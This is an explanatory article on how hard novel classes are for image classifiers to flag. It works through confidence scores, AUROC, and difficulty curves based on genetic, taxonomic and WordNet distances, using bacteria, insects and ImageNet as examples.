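# How Hard Is a New Class to Detect? Grading Novel Classes by Their Distance from the Training Classes

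## Detecting new classes, and why one average hides the difficulty

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Its makers choose the list before training, and the classifier will wrongly assign a picture of anything else to one of the listed classes. Researchers therefore try to add a detector that flags such pictures, so that a person can look at them or the system can respond cautiously. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" for this work. Other researchers in a related literature call it "open-set recognition", and the two literatures share many of their test sets.

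Suppose an insect classifier whose classes include the monarch butterfly is shown three pictures from outside those classes: a viceroy butterfly, a mayfly and a rubber gasket. The gasket has almost nothing in common with the training pictures, while the mayfly shares wings and six legs with the insects in them. The viceroy differs from the monarch by one black line across the hindwing. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, report that all 525 of their classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. A detector that works on gaskets may be useless on viceroys, so its success rate on a mixture of pictures depends heavily on what the mixture contains.

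The monarch is a *known class*, one on which the classifier trained. The viceroy, the mayfly and the gasket are *novel classes*, absent from its labelled training data. Which classes are novel depends on the list of training classes, and a butterfly specialist would probably include the viceroy. To tell known classes from novel ones, researchers use the classifier to compute a *confidence score* for each image, with a formula that should give higher values on known classes. They then pick a threshold and flag every image that scores below it. They often choose the threshold that lets 95% of known-class images through, which requires no novel images. The classifier and the score together make up the *detector*, so changing the score gives a different detector even if the classifier stays the same.

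Because the threshold is a choice, researchers mostly compare detectors using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on it. The curve plots the share of known-class images that the detector accepts against the share of novel-class images that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under the curve is the probability that a random known-class image gets a higher score than a random novel-class image. Suppose two monarchs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two viceroys score 0.7 and 0.3. The monarch scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that novel images tend to score as *more* familiar than known ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, running from "excellent" above 0.9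 down to "fail" below 0.6.

### Six confidence scores

Most of the scores start from the classifier's last layer, which produces one raw number per class, the *logit*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The **softmax score** is the largest of these probabilities. It is the oldest of the six and the usual baseline, but taken at face value it is a poor guide to certainty. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. The score still separated digits from noise fairly well, because detection depends only on how the inputs are ranked. Most real digits scored higher than the noise, and the AUROC was 0.90.

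**Max-logit** is the largest logit before the conversion to probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the softmax score discards the overall level of the logits, which carries some information about familiarity. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) prefer max-logit for this reason in *Open-Set Recognition*. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) give another reason in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. With hundreds of classes, a picture of a known dog breed can get a low softmax score merely because the probability spreads over several similar breeds. On a classifier with 1,000 classes, using max-logit instead of the softmax score raised their AUROC against photographs of textures from 0.80 to 0.87. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten quite distinct classes, the average gain was 0.0014.

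**ODIN** keeps the softmax score but changes what goes into it. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) divide all logits by a constant, the temperature, set to 1,000 in one experiment. They also shift every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the score. This tends to raise the scores of known-class images more than those of novel ones, which widens the gap between the two groups.

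The **energy** score combines all the logits as log Σ exp(z(j)), signed so that known classes score higher. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show two images that energy separates much more clearly than softmax does. An image from CIFAR-10, on which the network had trained, had a softmax score of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, while a photographed house number scored 0.99 and 7.11. Newer detectors build on these quantities. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, because some classes get large logits on almost everything. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the gap between the top logit and the rest, which tends to be smaller for novel classes.

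The two remaining scores use *features*, the list of numbers a network computes for an image before its answer, instead of logits. The **Mahalanobis** score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, averages the features of each known class and measures how far a new image lies from the closest average, adjusting for how the training features vary. This assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features and found that the clouds were not bell-shaped. Their **nearest-neighbour** score does not make this assumption. It rescales every feature list to length one and takes the distance to the k-th closest training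 image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. For both scores, a short distance means high confidence.

### Where the classes come from

Experiments on novel classes need many such classes, and most researchers take them from ImageNet. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, an English database that groups words by meaning. Each group is called a *synset*, short for synonym set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the example of "crane", which has one synset for the bird and another for the machine. WordNet also arranges its nouns from general to specific, so "swan" sits below "aquatic bird", "bird", "vertebrate" and "animal".

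The full collection, ImageNet-21K, holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. The organisers of a yearly recognition contest selected 1,000 of those classes to make ImageNet-1K, which has 1,281,167 training images, according to *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), and 50,000 validation images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that no class in the selection is an ancestor of another, so "dog" cannot appear alongside "beagle". *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes but only three classes of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. An unfamiliar breed of dog therefore has over a hundred close relatives among the known classes, while an unfamiliar profession has almost none.

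The usual experiment trains a classifier on ImageNet-1K and draws its novel classes from the other 20,000 or so ImageNet classes. These need cleaning first. Each image has only one label, which can come from any level of the class hierarchy. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) shows two photographs of cows, one labeled "cow" and the other "animal". A leftover class such as "animal" may therefore contain pictures of known classes, and a test that counted them as novel would penalize a detector for correctly recognizing them. Some classes are also very small, with ten images or fewer. Ridnik and colleagues dropped every class with fewer than 500 images, which left 11,221 classes. This removed about half the classes but only 13% of the images.

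### Near, far, and two kinds of change

Researchers have long accepted that some novel images are harder to flag than others. Liang and colleagues noticed in 2017 that detection got worse as the test images became statistically more similar to the training images. Researchers usually allow for this by sorting whole test sets into two bins and reporting one average for each. *Near* sets resemble the known classes, and *far* sets contain images such as textures, house numbers or scenery. The sorting criteria vary, even within OpenOOD, a common suite of such tests. According to Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, OpenOOD sorts the test sets for CIFAR by content and those for ImageNet by measured difficulty.

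"Near" and "far" also don't specify in what respect a set is near or far. A *semantic shift* changes what the picture shows, such as a viceroy in place of a monarch. A *covariate shift* changes only how the picture shows it, such as a monarch drawn in pencil, blurred in a photograph, or so close up that one wing fills the frame. A detector for novel classes should flag the viceroy but not the drawn monarch. In the probabilistic terms Galil and colleagues use, a covariate shift keeps the same set of labels but changes the distribution of images within each label, whereas a semantic shift changes the set of labels.

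Real test sets often mix new meaning with low-level differences between image sources. In one standard test, the classifier trains on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and then has to flag bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies from a different image set. These classes are certainly new, but Vaze and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a good result whether the detector responded to the new meaning or to some low-level difference between the two sources. The same objection applies to any far test set that comes from another collection, with its own cameras, cropping and image quality. Drawing the novel classes from ImageNet-21K reduces the problem, since ImageNet-1K comes from the same collection, but probably does not remove it, because classes also differ in their typical backgrounds and framing.

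### What the average leaves out

Whatever goes into a bin, the reported figure is a pooled AUROC: every novel image in one heap, compared with every known image. The pooled figure has a simple relation to the classes inside it. Suppose there are m known-class images and C novel classes with n images each. For one novel class c, compare each of its images with each known image and count the pairs in which the known image scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Call the count W(c). There are m × n pairs, so

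AUROC(c) = W(c) / (m × n)

Now pool the classes. The known images are the same ones as before, the number of pairs is m × n × C, and the wins simply add up:

AUROC(pool) = [W(1) + … + W(C)] / (m × n × C) = [AUROC(1) + … + AUROC(C)] / C

When every novel class has the same number of images, the pooled AUROC is exactly the plain mean of the per-class AUROCs, however the scores are distributed. If the classes differ in size, the mean is weighted by the number of images in each class. Galil and colleagues use 50 test images for every novel class, so the plain mean applies to their experiments. The share of novel images that a threshold fails to detect averages in the same way, provided the threshold is set using only the known images.

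A mean can come from very different sets of numbers. Here are two invented detectors for the insect classifier, with their AUROC on each novel class and on three mixtures of the classes:

| Novel images | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Gasket | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mayfly | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Viceroy | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers of each | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% gaskets, 10% mayflies, 10% viceroys | 0.89 | 0.785 |
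| 10% gaskets, 10% mayflies, 80% viceroys | 0.61 | 0.715 |

With these numbers, A and B tie on the equal mixture, and A scores higher only when gaskets outnumber viceroys. A is therefore the better choice for a camera over a conveyor belt, where most new objects are pieces of hardware, while B suits a butterfly survey where viceroys are common. A benchmark's mixture determines its ranking in the same way, and that mixture usually reflects which image sets were easy to get.

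Something similar happens with real detectors. Sun and colleagues compared several scores on one CIFAR-10 classifier, using five outside image sets as the novel material. The softmax score had a higher average AUROC than the Mahalanobis score, 0.909 against 0.865, but the order reversed on house numbers, where Mahalanobis reached 0.978 and softmax 0.913. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, Mahalanobis fell to 0.696 while softmax reached 0.886. The averages hide this reversal, although the comparison is between whole image sets and doesn't yet show how the scores perform on classes of graded difficulty. Galil and colleagues warn against choosing a detector on pooled results for much the same reason, since the best detector overall may not be the best at the level of difficulty a given application will face.

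The obvious remedy is a *difficulty curve*, which plots detection performance against some graded measure of how hard or how distant the novel classes are. Reading one takes some care, because AUROC has a ceiling. Suppose the scores of the known images and of the novel images both follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, and the two means lie d standard deviations apart. Draw one image from each group and subtract the novel score from the known score. The difference is again normal, with mean d × σ. Its standard deviation is √2 × σ, because the variances of the two scores add. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

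AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The last column of the next table shows what the same separation means in use, with the threshold at the point where 95% of known images pass.

| Separation d | AUROC | Novel images wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |

The gap between the two groups grows by the same amount from each row to the next, but the AUROC rises by 0.26, then 0.16, then only 0.06. A curve of AUROC against distance will therefore flatten towards the easy end even if each unit of distance separates the scores equally, so a flat stretch near the top is weak evidence that distance has stopped mattering. Small differences there still matter, since raising the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98 cuts the share of images wrongly accepted from 36% to 9%.

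The invented detectors A and B no longer tie on this scale. A's three AUROCs correspond to separations of about 2.3, 0.95 and 0.2, with a mean of 1.15. B's correspond to about 1.2, 0.95 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.96. Their tie came partly from averaging AUROCs.

Real scores are seldom distributed this neatly. Softmax scores for known classes, for example, pile up just below 1, as the plots in Liu and colleagues show. The formula still holds if some order-preserving rescaling makes both groups normal with equal spread, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the spreads still differ after rescaling, the exact numbers change, but AUROC still flattens as it approaches its ceiling.

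A difficulty curve also needs a horizontal axis, and researchers have tried four main candidates:

- genetic distance, for living things, which compares the DNA of a novel class with that of the known ones;
- distance in WordNet, which counts the steps between two classes in the hierarchy of meanings;
- feature distance, which measures how far an image lies from the training images inside some neural network;
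- the classifier's own confidence, which ranks a novel class as hard if its images get high scores.

Genetic and WordNet distances are available before anyone trains a classifier. Feature distance depends on which network computes the features, and a confidence ranking comes from the detector being tested.

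## Bacterial genomes: detection plotted against genetic distance

An early difficulty curve comes from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, in which Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to identify bacteria from short stretches of their DNA, as a hospital might do with blood from a patient with sepsis. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria nobody has identified yet, so a classifier in real use would constantly receive sequences from novel classes.

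Ren and colleagues used genera, the level of classification just above species, as classes and separated known from novel by date of discovery. The ten known genera, including *Salmonella* and *Mycobacterium*, were all discovered before 2011. The 60 novel test genera were discovered from 2016 onwards, and another 60, discovered from 2011 to 2015, were used for tuning. They cut the genomes into fragments of 250 letters (A, C, G or T), roughly the length that sequencing machines produce, and a detector has to assess each fragment on its own.

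To measure distance, they picked one genome at random from each genus and counted how often each short "word" of letters occurs in it. Two genomes with similar normalized word counts are close, and earlier studies had found that this measure follows evolutionary distance. The distance of a novel genus c from the known classes is the smallest of its ten distances:

D(c) = min over known genera k of d(c, k)

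Unlike steps in WordNet, D does not depend on how people group words. However, it uses only one genome per genus and does not account for how many known genera lie nearby.

### The likelihood ratio, step by step

One of the two detectors that Ren and colleagues plotted against this distance uses no class labels. They trained a network on fragments from the known genera to predict each letter from the letters before it. Adding up the logarithms of its predictions gives the log-likelihood of a whole fragment:

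log p(x) = Σ log p(x(i) | x(1), …, x(i−1))

Fragments unlike the training data should get a low likelihood, but detecting them by likelihood gave an AUROC of only 0.626. Ren and colleagues found that the likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A novel fragment could therefore get a high likelihood from its letter composition alone, without containing any pattern typical of a known genus.

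Their correction treats a fragment as a background part B, which reflects general composition, and a distinctive part S. If the two are independent, the log-likelihood splits in two:

log p(x) = log p(B) + log p(S)

Nobody can see which letters belong to which part. Ren and colleagues therefore trained another network of the same design on the same fragments after randomly mutating about 10% of the letters. The mutations break up distinctive patterns but leave the composition mostly intact, so this background network, p₀, learns mainly the composition. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, which is the logarithm of their ratio:

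LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p(B) − log p₀(B)] + [log p(S) − log p₀(S)]

If both networks model the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero and only the distinctive part remains. Guessing at random among four letters would give a 250-letter fragment a log-likelihood of 250 × ln(1/4), or about −347. Suppose, as an invented example, that a known fragment of this length gets −320 from the main network and −335 from the background network, while a novel fragment with a common composition gets −310 and −314. The main network's likelihood alone makes the novel fragment look more familiar. The log-likelihood ratio correctly ranks the known fragment as more familiar, with 15 against 4 for the novel one.

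On the real fragments, the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. The gain was far larger on an image test with clothes as the known classes and handwritten digits as the novel ones. The likelihood in that test depended mostly on the number of black pixels, and using the ratio instead raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996.

The other detector is an *ensemble*, a set of 20 classifiers trained separately on the ten known genera from different random starting points. Ren and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of all 20 and took the largest average as the confidence score. This gave an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.634 for the softmax score of a single classifier and 0.525 for the Mahalanobis score.

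### Sixty genera and two curves

Ren and colleagues list the distance and both AUROCs for every novel genus. Grouped by distance, 58 of the 60 give these averages, with the lowest and highest genus in parentheses:

| Distance to nearest known genus | Novel genera | Likelihood ratio | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 14 | 0.80 (0.66–0.90) | 0.74 (0.57–0.86) |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 18 | 0.79 (0.70–0.90) | 0.73 (0.49–0.91) |
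| 0.15 to 0.20 | 22 | 0.73 (0.59–0.84) | 0.65 (0.39–0.82) |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 4 | 0.71 (0.66–0.80) | 0.58 (0.31–0.83) |

For both detectors, average AUROC falls as the novel genera get closer to the training genera, but the ranges within each row are wide. Over all 60 genera, the correlation between distance and AUROC was 0.570 for the likelihood ratio and 0.277 for the ensemble. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit on distance accounts for about 32% of the variance in AUROC between genera for the likelihood ratio and 8% for the ensemble.

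Distance and detection are only loosely related across individual genera. *Sulfitobacter* is the most distant genus, at 0.331, yet the likelihood ratio reaches an AUROC of only 0.779 on it. *Fuerstia* is closer, at 0.266, and easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.887. Some of the scatter may come from how distance is measured, since a randomly chosen genome can represent its genus poorly. The ceiling on AUROC probably has little effect here, because no genus scores above 0.91.

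Much of the gap between the two correlations comes from *Lelliottia* and *Leclercia*, the two genera missing from the table, which lie closer than 0.10. The likelihood ratio barely detects *Lelliottia* (0.535), which lies at 0.095, but the ensemble detects it easily (0.866). Without these two genera, the correlations are about 0.46 and 0.40, so they differ little.

Taxonomy may explain why the ensemble does so well on such close relatives. *Lelliottia* and *Leclercia* belong to the order Enterobacterales, as do three of the ten known genera, *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Yersinia*. Two more novel genera from that order, *Tatumella* and *Plesiomonas*, follow the same pattern, with AUROCs above 0.81 for the ensemble and at most 0.66 for the likelihood ratio. The pattern reverses for the actinobacteria, which include eleven of the novel genera but only one known genus, *Mycobacterium*. On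 these eleven, the ensemble averages 0.50, which is chance level, while the likelihood ratio averages 0.72. The most extreme case is *Dietzia*, at a distance of 0.147, where the ensemble gets 0.306 and the likelihood ratio 0.796.

A *Lelliottia* fragment resembles several known genera, so the softmax probability probably spreads over them, as it does over similar dog breeds, and the low maximum marks the fragment as novel. A *Dietzia* fragment resembles only *Mycobacterium*, which can then receive nearly all of the probability. The minimum distance D cannot separate these cases because it measures only the distance to the nearest known genus. D predicts detection by the likelihood ratio better than detection by softmax probability, which is not surprising because the ratio depends on letter patterns, much as D does, and does not spread probability over classes. One could test this explanation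 by retraining the ensemble without *Salmonella* and *Yersinia* and checking whether *Lelliottia* becomes harder to detect.

### DNA distance and photographs

For bacteria, the distance and the detector are both based on DNA. Impiö and Raitoharju (2024), in *Improving Taxonomic Image-based Out-of-distribution Detection With DNA Barcodes*, tested whether DNA is also informative about images. They used 460,009 images of small freshwater animals, mostly insects, in 39 classes. They trained 39 classifiers, each with a different class left out, and recorded which known classes each classifier assigned the left-out images to.

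To measure distance, they took one DNA barcode per class, a standard stretch of a single gene, from a public database. They compared barcodes position by position with a formula that allows for some letter changes being more common than others. Across pairs of a held-out class and a known class, the correlation between DNA distance and the share of held-out images assigned to that known class was −0.38, so held-out images were more often mistaken for closer relatives. Distance accounts for about 14% of the variance in that share. The reported p-value, around 10⁻³⁰, overstates the certainty because each class appears in many pairs and the shares for a held-out class must add up to 1. The barcodes also came from different specimens than the ones photographed.

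At one extreme, when the caddisfly *Polycentropus irroratus* was missing from training, the classifier assigned 95% of its images to *Polycentropus flavomaculatus*, its closest relative by DNA. At the other, when the small clam *Sphaerium* was missing, it assigned 41% of the clam images to *Oxyethira*, another caddisfly and the second most distant class by DNA.

This correlation concerns which classes the misclassified images are assigned to, which is a slightly different question from whether a detector would flag them. Impiö and Raitoharju also used it for detection, in the case where a bulk DNA test of a water sample shows that a particular unfamiliar species is present but not which photographs show it. They ranked images as more likely to be novel if the classifier had assigned them to a close relative of that species. Starting from max-logit, the best version of this method raised the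 average AUROC from 0.801 to 0.856, although it worsened detection of *Sphaerium*.

When a detector uses only barcodes, genetic distance can serve as the confidence score. *Performance and Limitations of Out‐Of‐Distribution Detection for Insect DNA Barcoding* includes a baseline that labels a sequence novel if it is further from its nearest known neighbour than 95% of that neighbour's species are from their nearest neighbours. The cutoff differs between species, so a distance that is normal for one species can indicate novelty for another.

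### Genus, family and order

Biological classification provides a coarser scale of distance that needs no sequencing. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species and graded novel species in seven steps. The closest rank that a novel species shares with any known species is genus at step 1, family at step 2, order at step 3 and class (birds or insects) at step 4. Steps 5 and 6 contain other animals, and step 7 contains plants and fungi. They trained every network from scratch because ImageNet pretraining might have included some of the "novel" species.

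Step 1 was the hardest, with a max-logit AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. Detection mostly improved with distance, but plants and fungi at step 7 were harder to flag than other animals at step 6. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear in the background of the training photographs, which would make them look familiar in a way that a biological scale doesn't measure.

Max-logit beat the other two scores up to step 6, but disagreement between members of an ensemble did better at step 7. When Lang and colleagues trained the network to represent genera, families and orders less strongly, the AUROC for birds at step 1 rose from 0.680 to 0.699, but detection of more distant species got worse.

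Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Insect*, tested 38 methods on moths, with geography as a rough guide to relatedness. Their novel species were moths from just outside the training region, moths from Australia, and other insects and arachnids. For northeastern North America, 75% of the nearby novel species share a genus with a known one, against 12% of the Australian species. Three of the scores gave these AUROCs:

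| Score | Nearby moths | Australian moths | Not moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.867 | 0.936 | 0.943 |
| Max-logit | 0.738 | 0.794 | 0.914 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.736 | 0.792 | 0.944 |

Softmax and Mahalanobis differ by 0.13 in AUROC on the nearby moths but score about the same on the non-moths, so a test on non-moths alone would miss the difference. The curve also changes with the region. For the Central American classifier, the share of species with a known relative in the same genus falls from 45% for nearby moths to 3% for Australian ones, but the softmax AUROC changes little, from 0.867 to 0.880. This may be partly because that classifier had 72,188 training images instead of 870,336.

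Detection also drops for close relatives in other recent work. *DeepTaxon* (2026) reports that the softmax score on a large network detected 92.9% of aircraft and 77.0% of cars, but 33.1% of dogs and 9.2% of butterflies, at a threshold that lowered the classifier's accuracy by at most 5%.

*TerraIncognita* (2025) objects that most of these tests only simulate new species, because they hold out species that biologists already know well. Chen and colleagues therefore added photographs from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, including nearly 60 moth species that are probably new to science. These moths' DNA differs from the closest match in a reference database by more than 1.5%, a common cutoff for separating sibling species. Scores that did well on the nearby moths generally also detected more of the novel species from the island when the threshold was set to wrongly flag fewer than 5% of known-species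 images.

Close relatives are not always hard to detect if the training data can include other species from the same group. Chen and colleagues trained some of their methods on pictures of 4,000 additional moth species, none of them in the test, and the best average AUROC for Central America was 0.919. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used additional species to learn a separate boundary around each known species, and reached 0.984.

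## Easy and hard ImageNet classes chosen by WordNet distance

WordNet covers every ImageNet class, including the many nonliving ones, such as gaskets, that can't be compared by genetic distance. Vaze and colleagues used WordNet for the ImageNet part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark, a set of tests that grade novel classes by how close they are in meaning to the known ones. The known classes are those of ImageNet-1K, and the candidates for novel classes are the remaining roughly 10,000 in the cleaned ImageNet-21K of Ridnik and colleagues.

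The distance d between two classes is the number of steps on the path that joins them in the hierarchy. The path goes up from one class to the most specific category that contains both, then down to the other class. If "monarch" and "viceroy" both sit directly below "butterfly", they are two steps apart. Vaze and colleagues measured the distance from each candidate c to all 1,000 known classes and added up the results:

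S(c) = Σ d(c, k), over all known classes k

They sorted the candidates by this total and picked two sets of 1,000, a "Hard" split with small totals and an "Easy" split with large ones. Each split has 50,000 images, the same number as the ImageNet-1K validation set, which supplies the known images.

### Results on the two splits

Vaze and colleagues tested two detectors, max-logit and ARPL+, both built on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. For each known class, ARPL+ learns a "reciprocal point", a location in feature space that represents everything outside the class. It gives an image high confidence if the image lies far from at least one of these points.

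| Detector | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, Easy | AUROC, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | 78.8% | 0.787 | 0.728 |
| ARPL+ | 78.2% | 0.793 | 0.740 |

Both detectors do worse on the Hard split, by 0.059 and 0.053, but even the Easy split is difficult. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the max-logit figures would correspond to known and novel means about 1.1 standard deviations apart on the Easy split and 0.9 on the Hard split. A threshold that accepts 95% of known images would then also accept about 70% of the novel images in the Easy split and 78% in the Hard split.

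An older measure of difficulty, called openness, depends only on the numbers of known and novel classes. To test how much the number of novel classes matters, Vaze and colleagues drew 1,000 at random and then 10,000. The AUROC fell by only about 0.006, a tenth of the gap between Easy and Hard. A small change is expected because the pooled AUROC is a mean over classes, and adding more randomly chosen classes doesn't change its expected value. If the per-class AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.15, say, the mean over 1,000 random classes would have a standard error of about 0.005. A change of 0.006 could then easily be due to chance, but the gap between Easy and Hard is much too large to be.

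Vaze and colleagues also used the splits to test whether better classifiers are better detectors. Across networks from five families, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.63 for the Easy split and 0.88 for the Hard one. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 40% of the variance in AUROC between networks on Easy classes and 77% on Hard ones. Within the ResNet family alone, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.99. One outlier, a vision transformer, had seen some of the novel classes during pretraining.

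Their explanation concerns the length of an image's feature vector, or its distance from zero. Longer vectors produce larger logits, which lower the training loss when the classifier is right but raise it when the classifier is wrong. Training should therefore lengthen the vectors of images that the network classifies reliably and keep the others short. Vaze and colleagues observed this in a small network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, where the vectors of known-class images grew much more during training than those of novel ones. A better classifier would then also have a wider gap in max-logit between known and novel images.

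This doesn't explain why the correlation is higher for Hard classes. Perhaps flagging a viceroy requires the same fine detail as telling two known butterflies apart, while flagging a more distant class requires less. The link between accuracy and detection may also not hold in general. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that higher accuracy went with better detection on small datasets but worse detection on large ones.

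### Sum or nearest class

Adding up the distances is a questionable way to measure difficulty. Suppose there are only three known classes and two novel ones:

| Novel class | Distances to the three known classes | Sum | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 12, 12 | 26 | 2 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 |

B has the smaller summed distance to the known classes, so it counts as harder under that measure. A counts as much harder if we use only the distance to the nearest known class, because a classifier could easily mistake A for its known sibling. A viceroy is like A because its resemblance to the monarch makes it hard to flag, no matter how many unrelated classes, such as gaskets and teapots, are also known.

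With 1,000 known classes, the nearest one hardly affects the sum at all. Dividing S(c) by 1,000 gives the average distance, and moving the nearest known class from ten steps away to two changes this average by 0.008. The sum mostly reflects where a class lies in the hierarchy as a whole. If a novel class c has a known sibling s, the two are equally far from every other known class (treating WordNet as a simple tree), so

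S(c) = S(s) + 2

The total for c therefore depends almost entirely on how far its sibling is from the other known classes. If the sibling is far from them, c can end up in the Easy split even though it has a known class right next to it.

The sum also tends to be lower for general categories. Moving from a category to one of its subcategories adds a step to the distance from every known class outside the subcategory and removes a step for every known class inside it, so the total rises unless the subcategory contains at least half of the known classes. A broad class such as "animal" would therefore tend to get a low total and count as Hard, although its pictures may well show known classes. Removing the ancestors of known classes before sorting would avoid this.

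Despite these weaknesses, the summed distance does capture some real difficulty, since AUROC is lower on the Hard classes than on the Easy ones. In the examples that Vaze and colleagues print, the Hard classes also look much more like their closest known class than the Easy ones do. Classes with a small summed distance probably have a close known class often enough for the two groups' averages to differ. This gives less support for using the sum to grade individual classes or to plot a curve with more than two points.

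Vaze and colleagues themselves used the nearest-class rule for birds. They described each of 200 species by how often each of 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill, appears in its photographs, and graded each novel species by its similarity to the closest known species. Max-logit scored 0.883 on the Easy species and 0.793 on the rest, a larger drop than on ImageNet, although the images and training also differed.

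The choice between the rules depends partly on the detector. With max-logit, one close relative may be enough to make a novel image look familiar. With the softmax score, several known relatives can make a novel class easier to flag, as seemed to happen with the bacteria in Ren and colleagues' experiment. In that case the sum would be misleading, because it counts each relative as a sign of difficulty.

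Other researchers have used WordNet to make coarser divisions. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, call a novel class near if at least one known class shares its parent category. This rule grades a novel class by its nearest known class, but with only two grades. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) uses three ImageNet tests that differ in how similar the known and novel classes are, and describes the one with the most distant classes as easy for detection. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes a hard test by dividing closely related ImageNet classes between the known and novel sides. The splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark also remain in use. *SphOR* (2025) reports results on the Easy and Hard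 classes, and *probly* (2026) lists the Hard ImageNet split as a near test set.

### Five levels by Lin similarity

Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, combined the nearest-class rule with a different measure of closeness and sorted 5,000 ImageNet classes into five levels. They first removed the ancestors of known classes, such as "cat", because "tiger cat" is in ImageNet-1K. They also removed all classes of person, classes with fewer than 782 images, any candidate with another candidate below it, and 70 classes they judged offensive or too vague. This left 5,146 classes.

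Counting steps treats every step as equally long, but a step from "animal" to "insect" rules out far more than a step between two narrow categories. Lin similarity takes this into account by using the information content of a category, which is high for narrow categories and low for broad ones:

IC(c) = −log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of all concepts in the hierarchy that fall under c. The similarity of two classes compares the information content of the most specific category that contains both, written LCS for "lowest common subsumer", with that of the classes themselves:

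Lin(a, b) = 2 × IC(LCS(a, b)) / [IC(a) + IC(b)]

The result is 1 for identical classes and 0 for classes that share only the root of the hierarchy. The base of the logarithm cancels, so it doesn't affect the result. In an invented hierarchy of 20,000 concepts, the monarch, the viceroy, the mayfly and the gasket each contain only themselves, so each has an information content of ln(20,000), or about 9.90.

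| Compared with the monarch | Shared category | Concepts in it | Its information content | Lin similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viceroy | Butterfly | 50 | 5.99 | 0.60 |
| Mayfly | Insect | 500 | 3.69 | 0.37 |
| Gasket | Object | 16,000 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Lin similarity is also less sensitive to how finely the makers of WordNet divided each branch. If they inserted an extra category between "insect" and "butterfly" that contained only the butterflies, the path from the monarch to the mayfly would become one step longer, but the number of concepts in each category would barely change, so the Lin similarity would barely change either.

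Sariyildiz and colleagues scored each novel class by its highest Lin similarity to any known class. They then ranked the classes and divided the ranking into five levels of 1,000 classes each, with small gaps between levels. Level 1 is the closest to ImageNet-1K and level 5 is the furthest.

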